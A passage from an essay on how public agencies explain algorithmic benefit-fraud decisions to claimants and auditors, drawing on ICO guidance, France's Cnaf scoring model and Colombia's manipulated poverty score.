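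Correct explanations can also appear to conflict, since SHAP gives the recent move no points under some comparisons. A caseworker who saw this might tell the claimant that the move didn't matter, although the letter mentions it. To avoid this, the agency should record its method and comparison and use the same ones for every audience.

The legal ground needs its own entry in the record, because the score also counts the move, which is not a legal ground for suspension. When the claimant proves the record wrong, the agency should add the correction and keep the original entry, so that an auditor can still see what the agency relied on in March.

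### Simple letters and faithful ones

The letter to the claimant should leave out the 40 points that came from the combination of the mismatch and the move, as it does now, because she doesn't need that technical detail to correct the tax record. The letter should still describe the decision faithfully, since a claimant who reads that her move made no difference could give up a valid objection to its use. The ICO's *Task 6* suggests presenting explanations in layers, with the most important information first and the rest available separately. The claimant could then ask for the points table.

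Sometimes the agency can simplify the model instead. Cnaf, France's national family benefits fund, uses a statistical model to choose some of the households whose benefits it checks for overpayment. One of the model's inputs describes whether the claimant and any partner work. According to the minutes of Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), 98% of lone parents fell into a category called "other situations", whether or not they had a job. Cnaf had drawn the categories by risk of overpayment. The ethics group found them unintuitive and recommended explaining or redrawing them to reflect people's actual work situations. Redrawing them might make the model somewhat less accurate, but Cnaf could then describe the input truthfully in one sentence.

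### When the evidence belongs to someone else

The housing claimant could prove her case most easily with a full copy of the tax record. But the record belongs to a stranger, and a copy would reveal that person's earnings, employer and date of birth. When the data behind a decision concern more than one person, the ICO's *Benefits and risks* tells organizations to assess this risk and document how much detail they can safely give.

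As a compromise, the letter above gives the claimant the employer's name and the amount, so she can recognize that the income isn't hers. The agency keeps the stranger's date of birth for a reviewer to compare with the claimant's. The stranger loses a little privacy, which seems acceptable when the claimant has lost her housing payments. If the case goes to a hearing, the person who decides it should see the whole record.

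The agency could have avoided most of this conflict by checking the date of birth before it suspended the payments. If the dates had matched, the record would almost certainly have been hers, and she could have had a full copy. If they hadn't, the agency would have had no reason to write to her about it.

### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Colombia provides evidence that people may manipulate a system once they know how it works. Its government used a poverty score, calculated from household interviews, to decide who could receive social benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cutoff for benefits. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

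Camacho and Conover attribute the break to corruption, and it was officials who had received the formula. Even before that, some local politicians had timed the interviews around elections. The case therefore supports monitoring insiders, for example by having auditors look for unusual numbers of scores just on the favorable side of a threshold. It is weaker evidence against telling a claimant which record counted against her. Colombia later began checking what people reported against 34 public and private databases, according to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. These checks make lying harder, but they also create more opportunities for the kind of false match that cost the housing claimant her payments.

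France has tried much fuller disclosure. In January 2026 Cnaf published the source code of the model it had just begun using, including every input and its weight. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model looks for households at risk of having received over €600 too much in six months. It is a logistic regression, which Cnaf chose because people can read the effect of each input from its coefficient:

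odds ratio = e^coefficient

A coefficient of about 0.69 doubles the odds of an overpayment (an odds ratio of 2). For a household with a 10% risk, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a risk of about 18%.

Some of these inputs are hard to exploit. One records whether a claimant has reduced the income figures the government entered on the form. A dishonest claimant who knows this can avoid the signal only by not reducing them, so disclosure may prevent the fraud. But it may also discourage an honest person from correcting a figure that is too high. Cnaf still presented the open code as part of its approach in an April press kit (Cnaf, 2026). A few months is not long enough to show whether publication led to more cheating, but the case makes it harder for other agencies to assume that a fraud model must be secret.

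Cnaf has been less open about its previous model. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and other organizations have been challenging Cnaf's scoring in France's highest administrative court since 2024. In La Quadrature du Net's court filing, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants complain that Cnaf defended the secrecy of the disputed code five days after publishing the new version. They had also asked for the older model's weights but had not yet received them. People whom Cnaf selected under the old model cannot check their scores with the new code.

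The ICO accepts that organizations may explain less of their reasoning in fraud detection than in other settings, but advises them to disclose as much as they can and justify any restriction. The housing agency should therefore always name the tax record, because the claimant cannot correct it otherwise. If the agency has evidence that fraudsters would respond to the explanation by hiding their moves, it could replace "your recent move" with "other information about your claim" where the law allows, but the auditor should still see everything.

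### Vendor secrets and cost

A vendor may object to disclosing how its model works, but the letter to the claimant contains no code, and the ICO doubts that the explanations it recommends would normally reveal trade secrets. The conflict is more serious with the auditor, who may need the weights, test results and a way to run cases. The vendor should provide these, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, ruling that disputed secrets should go to a regulator or court.

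An agency has to settle this before it buys an AI system. The ICO's *Policies and procedures* holds an organization responsible for its decisions even when another company supplied the system. If a vendor won't provide version histories or error rates, the agency can't complete its decision record. The ICO also plans guidance for public bodies on buying AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

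The evidence that cost is a serious obstacle is mostly opinion. Companies that the ICO consulted before writing its guidance generally felt they had the technical ability to explain AI decisions, but were concerned about cost, commercial secrecy and people gaming the system (WiredGov's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*). LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns that the duty to give clear explanations may discourage councils from automating decisions, but neither source estimates the cost.

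Cnaf's ethics group considered how the model's effects would change if it looked for overpayments of at least €1,000 instead of €600. According to the minutes, this would require building a new model, including a new selection of inputs, and the work would be disproportionate. An auditor would want this comparison to judge the threshold. But the agency would have to do the work only once per model. Even if it took 2,000 hours, that would be 45 seconds for each of the roughly 160,000 checks that the model prompted in 2024. The work of writing letters to individuals, by contrast, grows with each case unless software fills them in from the decision record.

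### Can an agency tell each audience what suits it?

Tailoring explanations to audiences lets an agency mislead them, as Australian officials did over Robodebt. The housing agency could reassure claimants that it tests for bias, and tell only the auditor that honest self-employed people are more than twice as likely to lose their payments.

The ICO's guidance suggests that where a rationale is complex, fairness and safety explanations can reassure people "without having to dive deeply" into it. That may be reasonable for a patient who wants to know whether a diagnostic tool is reliable, but someone whose payments have stopped needs the tax record more than reassurance.

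Publishing everything to everyone would not solve the problem, because code shows how a model calculates a score, but group statistics are needed to see whom it selects. In the French model, by Cnaf's own figures, lone parents account for 40% to 43% of the highest 5% of scores, depending on which part of the model applies, compared with 27% of large, long-lasting overpayments. A reader of the published code might still conclude that the model treats lone parents neutrally, because "other situations" is the reference category, with an odds ratio of 1, and does not raise anyone's score. Other inputs, such as income and benefits received, presumably account for lone parents' larger share of high scores.

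An agency may also withhold such statistics for decent reasons. The ethics group was warned that publicizing lone parents' reporting errors could revive old suspicions that they lie about living alone. The concern is reasonable, but lone parents also need those figures to judge whether the extra checks are justified. Cnaf posted the minutes online, including the finding that 31% of lone parents' files contained a long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18% on average.

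The ICO's main safeguard is documentation. The ICO advises organizations to record why they prioritized some types of explanation and why they withheld any details. It also advises them to log each explanation they send, with a reference number and a time stamp. These records are useful, but each agency writes its own and the guidance is voluntary.

The agency should therefore give auditors the actual letters along with the decision records, and let claimants request the explanation the caseworker saw, with any deletions marked. Auditors could read a random sample of the letters instead of all of them. If one letter in 20 contradicts its record, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

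The auditor also needs to check some decision records against outside evidence, such as payslips or a call to the employer, because explanations can be consistent even when the tax record is wrong.
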